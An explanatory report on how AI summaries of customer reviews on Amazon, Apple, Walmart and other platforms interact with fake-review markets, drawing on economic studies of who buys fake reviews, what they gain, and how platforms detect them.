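# How AI summaries of customer reviews change review fraud and its detection

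## How do AI review summaries work, and what counts as review fraud?

A review summarizer is software that condenses many customer reviews into a short text, a list of themes, or both. Most summarizers use a language model, an AI system that has been trained on text and can read and write prose. Amazon introduced a summarizer in August 2023. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) lists Walmart, Best Buy, Yelp, Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store among the other platforms that have adopted them. The summary usually appears above the reviews.

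Sellers were paying for favorable reviews, and platforms were trying to catch them, well before software could write a passable paragraph. A fake review then had to persuade the people who read it or shift a product's average star rating. Now it may also change the AI summary that shoppers see first, or the advice that an AI assistant gives to someone who never opens the reviews.

A shopper may see other customers' opinions as a star average, an AI summary or an answer from a shopping assistant. Search Engine Land reported that in Amazon's 2023 test version, the summary appeared under the heading "Customers say", with a notice that AI had generated it from the text of customer reviews. Below it were attributes such as "ease of use", which shoppers could tap to see the reviews that mentioned them. A shopping assistant is an AI system that answers questions about products or services, recommends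 them or buys them for the user, partly based on reviews.

Since 2019, Amazon has let buyers leave a star rating without writing anything. These ratings contain no text to summarize, so an AI summary can reflect only the customers who wrote something.

### How Amazon makes its summary

Amazon's engineers outlined their system in AWS's *Going beyond AI assistants*, a May 2025 post from the company's cloud-computing arm. Zhai and Ching, who work at business schools at Harvard and Johns Hopkins, add detail from other sources. Put together, the process runs like this:

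1. Amazon takes the written reviews from verified purchases.
2. A keyword-extraction model finds the themes, the topics that many reviews mention. For a Fire TV these might include picture quality and ease of installation.
3. A second model scores sentiment, that is, how positive or negative the text is about each theme. According to Zhai and Ching, it codes each review's mention of a theme as positive or negative, and then combines the codes into one verdict for the theme.
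4. The page labels each theme: a green check mark for positive, an orange minus sign for negative, grey for neutral.
5. A small language model writes the paragraph from the themes and their average sentiment.

To save money and improve accuracy, the engineers used older machine-learning methods for extraction and scoring, and the language model only for writing. If Zhai and Ching are right about the last step, the language model writes the paragraph from a digest of the reviews, not from the reviews themselves. A seller's influence is then mostly limited to which themes make the list and whether mentions of them are counted as positive.

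AWS also says that Amazon's system keeps the summaries up to date by running in batches, storing its results, and adding new reviews as they arrive without reprocessing the old ones. The post does not explain whether a stored summary changes when Amazon later deletes a review as fake. If deleted reviews still influenced the summary, a seller would continue to benefit from them after Amazon had caught the fraud.

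Zhai and Ching write that Amazon scores only the reviews that mention an extracted theme. The engineers name the components but do not say what happens to a review that shares no theme with the others, so Zhai and Ching's claim is an inference, though a natural one. But Amazon itself says the summary covers features and opinions that customers mention frequently, so a complaint from only one buyer is unlikely to appear, however serious it is.

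### Other shops, other formats

Amazon and Best Buy summarize reviews with both a paragraph and a list of themes with sentiment labels. Yelp shows only the themes, and Apple's App Store shows only a paragraph. The format affects how easily readers can check the summary. Amazon shows how many reviews mention each theme and links to those reviews, whereas someone given only a paragraph has to search the reviews themselves.

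Apple's system uses language models at nearly every stage. It first filters out reviews containing spam, profanity or fraud. One model then breaks each remaining review into "insights", each a single statement about one topic with one sentiment. Another model gives each insight a topic name, and the system merges topics that mean the same thing. The system then selects insights, giving priority to popular topics but also considering balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness. It gives less weight to matters outside the app, such as food quality in a review of a delivery service. A final model turns the selected insights into a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters.

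Before the summary is written, Apple checks that the chosen insights are consistent with the app's overall rating. This should stop a summary from being much more positive than the rating, but it doesn't help if fake reviews have already raised the rating. In Apple's quality tests, human raters judged, among other things, whether each sample summary faithfully represented the reviews that went into it, so a summary that faithfully repeated fake reviews would pass. Keeping fake reviews out of summaries therefore depends heavily on the first filter, about which Apple gives no details.

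In October 2025, Walmart announced AI-generated audio summaries that combine customer reviews with product descriptions (Walmart, 2025). A listener who hears that a blender is quiet may be hearing customers' opinions or the product's sales copy.

### Assistants that read reviews

On May 13, 2026, Amazon renamed its assistant from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping. Amazon says the assistant's sources include customer reviews, the product catalogue, customers' questions and answers, and material from the web. The assistant can answer questions typed into the main search bar, and Amazon says it also compares products by features, prices and reviews, writes overviews on product pages, and buys an item once the price falls to a level the user has set. More than 400 million customers used it in the year to October 2026, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*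 (Constantin, 2026), though that count presumably includes the months when it was still called Rufus.

Walmart launched its equivalent, Sparky, in June 2025. Walmart's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025) lists synthesizing reviews as one of Sparky's functions. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Sparky can now turn a photo of a handwritten shopping list into a full cart, and that it picks the brand when the list doesn't name one. It is unclear how much reviews affect that choice, but a shopper who accepts the cart may not have read reviews of anything in it.

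General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini also handle shopping, and Walmart has announced integrations with both. Their access to reviews is less certain. Shopifreaks' *Amazon sunsets Rufus chatbot and launches Alexa for Shopping* (2026) reports that Daniel Rausch, Amazon's top Alexa executive, argued that Amazon's tool beats those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity because it reads customer reviews directly and does not depend on scraping web results. Rausch was promoting his company's product, but shops do have some control over outside assistants' access. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, from its site. Constantin reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts the next month that few customers do much shopping through outside agents yet. If he is right, shops' own assistants currently matter more for review fraud than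 outside ones.

### Fake, incentivized and verified reviews

A fake review does not report a real, freely given opinion, usually because a seller paid for it or a rival wrote it. Amazon's own definition covers reviews that intentionally mislead because they are not impartial, not authentic or not meant for the product in question.

An incentivized review is one that a customer writes in return for a free or discounted product, with no requirement that the review be positive. A seller who does require praise, for example by refunding the price only after a five-star review appears, is buying fake reviews. In practice the line can blur, because a reviewer who hopes for more free products has a reason to be favorable.

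A verified review is one that the platform has linked to a purchase or transaction, but it can still be fake. Zhai and Ching describe how sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private groups on Facebook, Twitter and Telegram. The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the full price, sometimes with an extra payment. The "verified" label is accurate because the purchase happened. Amazon's decision to summarize only verified reviews therefore makes fraud more expensive but does not prevent it.

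Sellers can manipulate reviews in three ways. They can add fake positive reviews to their own products, add fake negative reviews to rivals' products, or suppress complaints, for instance by paying unhappy customers to delete their reviews. Suppression requires no fake text, and the remaining reviews may all be sincere, so software that looks for fake writing can't detect it.

### How much one review counts

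A review's weight is how much it changes what the buyer sees. In a simple average of *n* star ratings, each review has a weight of 1/*n*.

In an invented example, a kettle has 80 genuine reviews that average 3.9 stars, and its seller buys 20 fake five-star reviews. If all 100 reviews have text and a verified purchase, and the shop shows an unweighted average, the new average is (80 × 3.9 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 4.12, so the fake reviews raise the rating by 0.22 stars.

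Twenty one-star fakes on an identical rival kettle would lower its average from 3.9 to 3.32. That drop of 0.58 is larger than the rise from twenty five-star fakes, because one star is much further from 3.9 than five stars is. Suppression takes fewer reviews and no fakes. If six of the 80 genuine reviews on the seller's own kettle give one star and the seller gets them removed, the average rises from 3.9 to about 4.14.

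Zhai and Ching, drawing on earlier work by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, report very few attacks on competitors on Amazon, even though on these numbers attacks look like better value than self-praise. They point to the high price of fake reviews and the large number of sellers. Presumably, when a seller pays to hurt one competitor among hundreds, all the others benefit too, whereas a seller who pays for self-praise keeps the benefit.

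A summary can give some of the kettle's 100 reviews more weight than others. A review that reads "Great, thank you" mentions no theme and may add nothing, while one that praises the speed, the handle and the colour can count under three themes. Zhai and Ching therefore count such a review several times when they estimate how much of the text Amazon's summaries represent. The wording matters as well as the stars, because the software scores sentiment from the text. A gushing five-star review and a grudging five-star review have the same effect on the average rating but may affect the summary differently.

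If the fakes hold a share *s* of the total weight, the summary can be treated as implying a star rating of 3.9 × (1 − *s*) + 5 × *s*, or 3.9 + 1.1*s*. With equal weights, *s* is 0.2 and the rating is 4.12, as before. If the fakes held 40% of the weight, the summary would read like that of a 4.34-star kettle. If the platform instead recognized and excluded half of the fakes and weighted the remaining reviews equally, *s* would be about 0.11 and the rating 4.02. Zhai and Ching find that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews more weight than their share of the reviews.

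The formula is a simplification, because a summary does not change gradually as reviews are added. A theme's label has only three possible values, so ten more happy mentions of the kettle's handle may change nothing if the label is already green, while one or two might turn a grey label green. An assistant's answer to a narrow question, such as whether the lid leaks, may depend on the three or four reviews that mention the lid, and each of those then has far more weight than one review in a hundred.

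### Measuring the effect of a summary

A rise in sales after a summary appears is weak evidence that the summary caused it, because many other things in a shop change at the same time. Economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. If sales rise by 10% for products with a summary and by 6% for products without one, economists attribute the difference of 4 percentage points to the summary, assuming that sales in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

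In *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, Wang and Wang compared Amazon products that received a summary with products that did not, using data on 3,781 products from February 2023 to February 2024. Amazon does not publish sales figures, so they estimated sales from sales rank, Amazon's ordering of products by recent sales, in which a lower number means more sales. They argue that self-selection is ruled out because sellers had no say in which products got a summary. However, Amazon still chose the products, and if it started with those whose sales were already growing faster, the comparison would attribute to the summaries growth that would have happened without them.

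Zhai and Ching use a variant of the method that groups products by how likely they are to have fake reviews, rather than by whether they have a summary. They test whether one group changed more than the other after the launch in August 2023.

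## Who buys fake reviews, when, and what do they gain?

The best evidence about who buys fake reviews comes from researchers who watched sellers recruit reviewers. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracks the ratings, prices and sales rank of Amazon products whose sellers were soliciting fake reviews. The figures below come from the fullest account of that study, the first chapter of a dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023).

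### A market on Facebook

Sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020 the researchers checked the top 30 groups in the search results every day. On average about 23 of them dealt in fake reviews, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day. Many people joined several groups, so adding these numbers up would overstate the size of the market. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

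Sellers posted a photo of the product and promised the usual refund through PayPal for a five-star review. To avoid alerting Amazon, they told the reviewer which words to search for and which product to pick from the results, instead of sending a link. They accepted only people in the United States who had already written Amazon reviews, and encouraged them to write long reviews with photos. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a cash commission averaging $6.24, with a maximum of $15. Those amounts date from 2019 and 2020, but Zhai and Ching describe the same arrangement in 2026.

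From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants scrolled through the groups every week, picked posts regardless of product type, and used the sellers' search words to find about 1,500 products on Amazon. They took a seller's first and last posts about a product as the start and end of the campaign. The median campaign lasted six days, and the average was 23. These dates are approximate. Ratings and sales often began to change as much as two weeks before the first post the assistants found, so some sellers had probably started earlier.

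### The sellers and their timing

Few of the products were new, and few had a bad reputation. The researchers compared them with other products that appeared in the same search results:

| | Products with fake-review campaigns | Other products in the same results |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 156 days | 466 days |
| Average rating | 4.4 stars | 4.2 stars |
| Share rated below four stars | 14% | 19.5% |
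| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |

Only 94 of the products were in their first month on Amazon, and about 8% had no reviews. The high ratings are hard to interpret because earlier fake review campaigns that the researchers missed may have produced them.

The products in the sample ranged from teeth-whitening kits to bug zappers, and the most common, humidifiers, made up only about 1%. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, though such brands may buy reviews through more private channels. The sellers of about 70% of the products could be matched to US trademark records, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China, mostly around Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

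Sellers typically began recruiting reviewers on Facebook after their products' sales had been falling for several weeks. At about the same time, many also cut their prices and bought more advertising on Amazon.

### What a campaign achieves

Once recruiting began, the average rating of each week's new reviews rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and was still elevated more than a month later. Products also moved up in Amazon's search results and kept most of that gain for two months after the campaign ended. But sales, which rose during the campaign, began to fall soon after the last Facebook post, even for new products with few reviews, which had gained the most at first.

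The dissertation reports average sales, partly estimated from sales rank, of about 16 units a week before recruiting and 20 afterwards, but these seem more likely to be daily averages. The products were already getting nearly six reviews a week before recruiting started, so if they sold only 16 units a week, more than a third of buyers would have had to write one. If the figures really are weekly, the paid reviewers' own purchases could explain the whole increase in sales, since the products also got about five more reviews a week after recruiting started.

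A rise in sales during a campaign doesn't prove that the fake reviews caused it, because the price cuts and advertising could also have raised sales. The researchers got a better test from a temporary change in Amazon's policy. In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and without its normal delay. As a result, review counts hardly grew for sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers, even though they had tried to buy fake reviews like the others.

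The researchers used 78 of these unlucky products as a control group and compared them with 1,412 products whose campaigns began at other times. They matched the groups on age, rating and number of reviews, which left 48 and 987 products, and ran a difference-in-differences analysis on sales rank. In the control group, the sales rank number rose by about 22% after recruiting began, which means sales were getting worse. In the other group it fell by about 16%, ending about 31% lower than if it had followed the control group. Prices, coupons and advertising changed by similar amounts in both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

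This is good evidence that fake reviews raise sales, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 45% for the 31% figure, and a percentage change in rank differs from a percentage change in units sold. The purge also coincided with the start of pandemic lockdowns in the United States. The analysis removes any shock that affected all products equally in a given week, but with only 48 control products, an unusual mix of goods could skew the estimate.

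### Could fake reviews help buyers?

A good new product may sell badly because it has no reviews, and so continue to get none. Economists call this the cold-start problem. If fake reviews brought in the first customers, and those customers then left genuine praise, buyers might not lose much from the deception.

Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, argued more generally that manipulation can leave buyers better informed. For example, two kettles might deserve 4.0 and 3.6 stars but have so few genuine reviews that luck could easily hide the difference. If the better kettle's seller buys enough fakes to add 0.3 stars and the worse kettle's seller adds only 0.1, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.6, and buyers can more easily identify the better kettle. If the worse kettle's seller adds more than the better one's, the gap shrinks. Dellarocas showed that manipulation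 makes reviews more informative if it always increases with quality, and less informative if it always decreases.

Which of these happens depends on whether an extra fake review is worth more to a good seller or a bad one. According to He's dissertation, good sellers would buy more if each increase in rating raised demand by more than the last. That is plausible where ratings affect search results, because a move from 4.4 to 4.6 stars might put a product on the first page, while after a move from 3.4 to 3.6 few shoppers would see it. Good sellers may also expect more repeat business from each customer they attract, which is the usual argument that they would spend more on advertising.

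By contrast, *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) models competing firms that post anonymous praise of themselves and finds that the firms with worse products spend more on it.

The Amazon data mostly support Mayzlin. After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of new reviews that gave one star rose by about 70%. Ratings should have held up if most of the fakes had been bought for good products. The increase was sharper for products that had fewer than 50 reviews when recruiting began. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than 20% of new reviews gave one star two months after the campaign. Sellers of these new or little-reviewed products could most plausibly have claimed to be solving a cold-start problem.

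Some of that 70% may arise because fake five-star reviews dilute the one-star share while a campaign runs. Suppose a product gets ten genuine reviews a week, one of them with one star, and a campaign adds ten five-star fakes a week. The one-star share is 5% during the campaign and 10% afterwards, even though genuine customers are as happy as before. But dilution can't explain why the products' overall ratings ended up lower than when recruiting began.

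The researchers also trained software to tell one-star reviews written before a campaign from those written after it, using only the text. It was right 61% to 75% of the time, depending on its settings, compared with about half for guessing. The later reviews used more words about poor quality and wasted money, such as "broke" and "disappoint". That fits with buyers having expected something better, though the difference in wording is modest.

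Fake reviews therefore don't seem to help buyers find good products among cheap, unbranded goods on Amazon. The study doesn't refute Dellarocas's mathematics or measure how many fake reviews each seller bought relative to the product's true quality. Good sellers might behave differently in a business that depends more on returning customers.

Dellarocas also found that in many settings where genuine opinions are already precise, firms of every quality would earn more if nobody could post fake reviews. But a firm that stopped alone would lose out, because buyers who expect every firm to post some fakes would discount its reviews too.

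### Hotels, restaurants and their rivals

Researchers usually can't observe people buying fake reviews, so they look for patterns that fraud would produce. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months, so faking a review was much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

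In October 2011 the researchers collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large US cities. For each hotel, they took the share of its TripAdvisor reviews that gave one or two stars and subtracted the same share on Expedia. Because the two sites may attract different travelers, a gap alone is weak evidence of fraud, so they tested whether it was larger for hotels with a nearby rival that had more reason to post fake reviews.

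The researchers found that the gap was 4.7 percentage points larger for hotels with an independent hotel within half a kilometer than for isolated hotels, provided that no neighbor belonged to a multi-hotel owner. If one did, the gap was about 2.5 points smaller. An average hotel, with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, had about six more negative reviews if it had an independent neighbor with a small owner. They also looked at five-star reviews to see which hotels were praising themselves. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more on TripAdvisor than the researchers would expect for a chain hotel with a large owner.

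The evidence of attacks on rivals is stronger than the evidence of self-praise. TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would produce extra five-star reviews without any fraud. When the researchers allowed for different tastes in the ten largest hotel brands, the effect of a hotel's independence on its five-star reviews was no longer statistically significant, although the effect of its owner's size still was. It is much harder to explain without fraud why TripAdvisor's users would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

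Mayzlin and colleagues argue that ownership matters because an owner with several hotels has more to lose from cheating. A fake review helps only one hotel, but if the owner gets caught, all of the owner's hotels may suffer. In Ireland, for example, TripAdvisor posted a warning about the Clare Inn after it emerged that an executive had solicited positive reviews. It also removed reviews of other hotels in the same group, although they didn't share a brand name. Personal stake may matter too, since an owner who keeps the hotel's profits gains more from cheating than an employee does.

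In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as a proxy for fraud. Yelp marked about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious and filtered them. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious reviews when their reputation was weak, either because they had few reviews or because they had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to cheat. When competition increased, restaurants became more likely to receive unfavorable fake reviews.

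The weakness of this method is that it measures what Yelp's software flags as suspicious, so the 16% figure is not a fraud rate. If the software were more likely to flag reviews of little-known restaurants, that alone would create part of the pattern. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation, and the results supported their main findings. Those findings also fit what happened on Amazon, where sellers turned to fake reviews when sales were falling.

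Fake negative reviews of rivals seem to be common enough to detect among hotels and restaurants but rare on Amazon. Part of the reason is the number of rivals, as explained earlier. Another is that the money from a purchase goes to the product's seller. An Amazon seller who pays for a fake review of its own product gets most of the purchase price back from Amazon, because the reviewer's order is also a sale. A seller who attacks a rival with a verified review pays the rival's full price and gets none of it back. On TripAdvisor, a hotel could post a fake review of its neighbor with only an email address.

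### When a fake review pays

A seller who cares only about profit will buy a fake review if

*w* × *v* > *c* + *q* × *L*

Here *w* is the weight of the review, *v* is the extra profit the seller would make if the rating rose to five stars, *c* is the net price of the fake, *q* is the chance of being caught because of it, and *L* is the resulting loss. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that profit rises in proportion to the rating.

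For a seller on Amazon, He's dissertation works out *c* in detail. The seller refunds the purchase price *P*, along with sales tax and the PayPal fee, and perhaps adds a cash commission *k*. Amazon then pays the seller *P* minus its own commission. The seller has also given away a product that cost money to make. If *m* is the gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, then

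*c* = *P*(1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *a*) + *k*

where *t* is the sales tax rate (about 6.6% on average), *f* the PayPal fee (2.9%) and *a* Amazon's commission (usually 8% or 15%). Each additional genuine sale earns the seller *P*(*m* − *a*). With no cash commission and no risk of getting caught, the number of extra sales needed to pay for one fake is

(1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *a*) / (*m* − *a*)

Price cancels out of this expression because a higher price raises the cost of a fake review and the profit on each extra sale in the same proportion. The result depends on the profit margin. The dissertation compares two $25 products, one that costs $15 to make and one that costs $20. If Amazon's commission is 8%, a fake review costs the first seller about $19 and each genuine sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to cover that cost. The second seller needs 8.1. With a 15% commission, they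 would need about 3.4 and 21.

This is another reason to expect sellers of worse products to buy more fake reviews, if products that cost less to make but sell for the same price are usually worse. They aren't always worse, since some manufacturers are more efficient.

When the reviewer also wants cash, the number of extra sales needed again depends on the product's price. With a 40% margin and an 8% Amazon commission, a $6.24 payment raises that number from 2.4 to about 4.4 for a $10 product, but only to about 2.6 for a $100 one. On a site where posting is free, a higher price increases the gain and hardly affects the cost. In Mayzlin and colleagues' mathematical model, the amount of faking is therefore proportional to the price.

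**The number of existing reviews** affects *w*. In a plain star average, a fake added to *n* existing reviews has a weight of 1/(*n* + 1). The earlier kettle has 80 genuine reviews that average 3.9 stars, so one five-star fake raises its average by 1.1/81, or about 0.014 stars. Suppose the kettle is like the $25 product that costs $15 to make. For the fake to produce 2.4 extra sales, a whole extra star would have to be worth about 180 sales while the fake has an effect. That figure would be about 20 if the kettle had only eight reviews, and about 1,760 if it had 800.

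A quarter of the products in the Amazon sample had more than 167 reviews, enough that one more fake would barely change the average rating. Their sellers were probably paying for more than a higher average. Fresh reviews may reassure people who read the newest ones first, and the gain in search position outlasted the gain in ratings. An AI summary could also give a fake more weight than the 1/(*n* + 1) it has in the average for a product with *n* earlier reviews, in which case a long history of genuine reviews would protect buyers less.

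**Brand strength** makes fake reviews less attractive. Buyers who already trust a brand give reviews less attention, so *v* is smaller. A large brand has more to lose if it gets caught, so *L* is larger. In Mayzlin and colleagues' model, doubling the damage from getting caught halves the amount of faking. Both effects are consistent with how few well-known brands appear in the Facebook groups and with the lower rates of suspected fraud among hotel and restaurant chains.

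For the small sellers in those groups, *q* × *L* seems to have been low. Amazon eventually deleted many of their reviews, but usually after the campaign was over, and the researchers did not see it punish sellers for buying reviews by banning them or removing their products.

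## How do platforms catch fake reviews, and does it still work when machines write them?

A platform can judge a review by its wording, its timing, the behavior of the account that posted it, and what else the same people have reviewed. Language models have made convincing wording very easy to produce. They don't by themselves give a seller old accounts, purchase records or reviewers with no links to one another, so evidence about accounts, timing and links now matters more.

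### Wording, accounts, timing and networks

The best-known early work on detecting fake reviews by their wording is *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott and colleagues, 2011). The researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to invent 400 glowing reviews of Chicago hotels. They mixed these with 400 five-star Tripadvisor reviews of the same hotels. Software that compared word use told the two sets apart almost 90% of the time, partly because real guests wrote more about concrete things such as the bathroom and the location.

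Wording was less useful on a working review site. Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, applied the same approach to reviews that Yelp had filtered out, and accuracy fell to about 68%. The software did much better with data on reviewers' behavior, such as how many reviews they posted in a day and what share were favorable. But the labels marking reviews as fake came from Yelp's own filter, so the software was learning to reproduce Yelp's decisions, which may not reliably identify fraud.

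Sellers know that platforms look at accounts. That is presumably why those in the Facebook groups wanted people who had already written Amazon reviews.

Timing can also reveal a campaign. The weekly number of reviews nearly doubled when those sellers began recruiting, and software can look for such jumps. But sudden public attention causes jumps too. Yelp placed more than 1,400 alerts on business pages in 2025 after surges of attention, and traced three quarters of the incidents to viral social media posts. Many of the people who post in such a surge have never visited the business, and their reviews mislead readers even though nobody paid for them.

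Network evidence comes from reviewers that products share. Suppose ten million people choose what to review at random. Among products with 100 reviewers each, about one pair in 1,000 would share a reviewer. If each seller instead recruited 20 of those reviewers from the same Facebook group of 16,000 people, about one pair in 40 would share one, which is 25 times as many. Real shoppers don't choose at random, but the difference is large enough to remain visible even with a good deal of ordinary overlap.

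*Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (He, Hollenbeck and three colleagues, 2022) used such links and found that Amazon products whose sellers bought fake reviews formed tight clusters. Software could pick out these clusters even without examples of known buyers to learn from. Which?, a British consumer organization, found a simpler case in which the same 19 reviewer profiles linked 168 businesses.

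A seller can avoid these links by using a new account for every review, but then none of the accounts has a history. Accounts with a convincing history are scarce, so sellers tend to share them, which creates the links.

### Amazon deletes many fakes, but late

The researchers who watched the Facebook groups also recorded which reviews later disappeared from Amazon. The 2021 draft by He and colleagues reports that roughly one third of reviews were deleted for products with fake-review campaigns. The later dissertation by He gives 43%, compared with 23% for other products in the same search results. These figures exclude reviews that Amazon blocked before publication.

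The 23% is surprisingly high. Some of it may come from campaigns that the research assistants missed, and some from genuine reviews that Amazon deleted by mistake.

The reviews Amazon deleted averaged 4.65 stars, and the rest averaged 4.24. The deleted ones were also about a fifth longer and had nearly twice as many photos, which readers might take as signs of sincerity. Sellers had asked for long reviews with photos, so Amazon seems to have targeted its deletions fairly well. On Yelp, Luca and Zervas found that longer reviews were less likely to be filtered, so a rule of thumb from one site can be wrong on another. The "verified" label was no help on Amazon, since 98% of the deleted reviews had it.

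Amazon deleted reviews too slowly. It took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53 days, while the median campaign to recruit reviewers lasted six days. By the time half of the deleted reviews were gone, most sellers had finished recruiting and gained their extra sales. Sellers caught in the March 2020 purge, when Amazon deleted reviews without delay, got no such increase in sales.

Some delay may be unavoidable, because a link between two products appears only after the same people have reviewed both. But a platform doesn't have to display a review, count it or include it in an AI summary while it waits for more evidence. Amazon also didn't seem to penalize these products by lowering them in its search results, even as it was deleting their reviews.

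### What removal figures can show

These data are from 2019 and 2020. For recent years, outsiders mostly have the platforms' own figures. Trustpilot (2026), a site where customers review companies, says it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) puts that at more than one in ten of the reviews it received. Tripadvisor (2025) publishes its report every two years, so its latest figures cover 2024. Google's figures are from Samantaray's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (2026). The only figure for Amazon here is older. The company told CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, that it had blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022.

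| Platform and year | Reviews submitted | Reviews blocked or removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | Not given | 7.8 million fakes | More than 10% |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 22 million | Removed by staff or through account closures | 11% |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million fraudulent reviews | About 9% |
| Google Maps (Samantaray), 2025 | About 1.3 billion | 292 million that broke any policy | About 23% |
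| Amazon (CHOICE), 2022 | Not given | More than 200 million suspected fakes | Unknown |

The shares don't show which platform is more honest or vigilant, because the platforms count different things. Google counts every breach of its policies, which can include abuse and off-topic posts. Yelp marks another 17% of reviews as "not recommended" and leaves them out of a business's rating.

Even with a consistent definition, the number of reviews removed would not reveal how many fakes remain. Suppose a site receives 100 reviews and removes ten as fake. It may have caught all the fakes, or there may have been 20, in which case ten remain and make up 11% of the reviews readers see. Some of the ten removed reviews may also have been genuine.

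Trends in removal rates are just as ambiguous. Trustpilot removed 6.1% of submitted reviews in 2023, 7.4% in 2024 and more than 10% in 2025. More people may be faking reviews, or Trustpilot may have become better at catching them. Trustpilot attributed the 2024 rise to better detection.

Yelp's removals rose even faster, from 3% of reviews in its 2024 figures to 11% a year later. But the 11% includes reviews removed because Yelp closed the accounts that posted them. Yelp closed 1.3 million accounts in 2025, and almost 890,000 of them were part of scams involving fake airline phone support. Much of the increase may therefore have little to do with restaurants posting fake reviews of themselves.

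Outsiders can measure some of what the platforms don't report. Which? set up a fake business and bought reviews for it through a broker, and within three weeks the business had 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot. One test isn't enough to estimate how often bought reviews escape detection, but it shows that reviews bought this simply could get through.

*Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study that tracked 2.7 million Google reviews after publication. Reviews that named a member of staff disappeared at almost exactly the same rate as others, despite a rule Google introduced in April. The

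 overall rate of 1.95% is low next to Google's 292 million, which suggests that Google does most of its filtering before a review appears. If so, the new rule may also work mainly at that stage, which a study of published reviews can't measure.

### When a machine writes the review

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and language models could tell real product reviews from machine-written ones by wording alone. People were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Language models did no better and sometimes worse.

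In the experiment, models tended to accept most reviews as real and to rely on superficial features such as length. People distrusted praise, and fake negative reviews fooled them especially often. If shoppers outside the experiment behave the same way, a seller can fool them more easily with fake criticism of a rival than with fake praise for its own product.

This test used general-purpose language models, and a detector trained for the job may do better. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a specially trained model recognized machine-written reviews that people could not. They also cite studies in which detectors failed on text from a language model they had not been exposed to before, which is the normal situation for a platform. Newer models have since replaced those of 2025 for both writing and detecting fake reviews, and it isn't clear which ability has improved more.

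Platforms see much more than a review's text, so the 50.8% figure does not measure how well they catch machine-written fakes. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to mechanized fraud unless they verify purchases reliably. Paid reviewers can get around verification by buying the product, but then a language model saves them only some typing, and the seller still has to refund the purchase. Machine writing reduces the cost of a fake much more on sites where anyone can post without buying anything.

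### Why AI wording is not proof of fraud

Becky Foley, who runs trust and safety at Tripadvisor, told CNBC that most AI-written reviews are genuine and come from ordinary travelers who want more polished prose. Tripadvisor still removes the ones it detects because it doesn't want its reviews to sound alike. It removed 214,000 in 2024. Foley gave no figures for how many were genuine, and it is hard to see how Tripadvisor could know for certain.

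Yelp forbids reviewers to use third-party AI tools, but the rule's wording allows Yelp to offer its own. In 2025 Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews that looked AI-written, or about 2% of submissions. Someone who describes a real dinner and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar breaks the rule without deceiving anyone about the restaurant.

Detectors also flag some human-written reviews by mistake, and these false alarms make up a larger share of flags when AI-written reviews are uncommon. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, ran the commercial detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera equipment. On Amazon, it flagged about 3% of reviews before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and about 6% afterwards. Nearly all of the earlier flags must have been false alarms.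 If false alarms continued at the same rate, about half of the later flags were also wrong. On Yelp, it flagged about 1.5% of reviews in July 2022 and 2.3% a year later, so under the same assumption roughly two thirds of the later flags were wrong.

The flagged reviews had much the same mix of star ratings as the others. If sellers had been posting a lot of machine-written praise, the flagged reviews should have had a larger share of five-star ratings. This is only weak evidence of honest use of AI, because a group that is half false alarms will resemble ordinary reviews whatever the other half contains.

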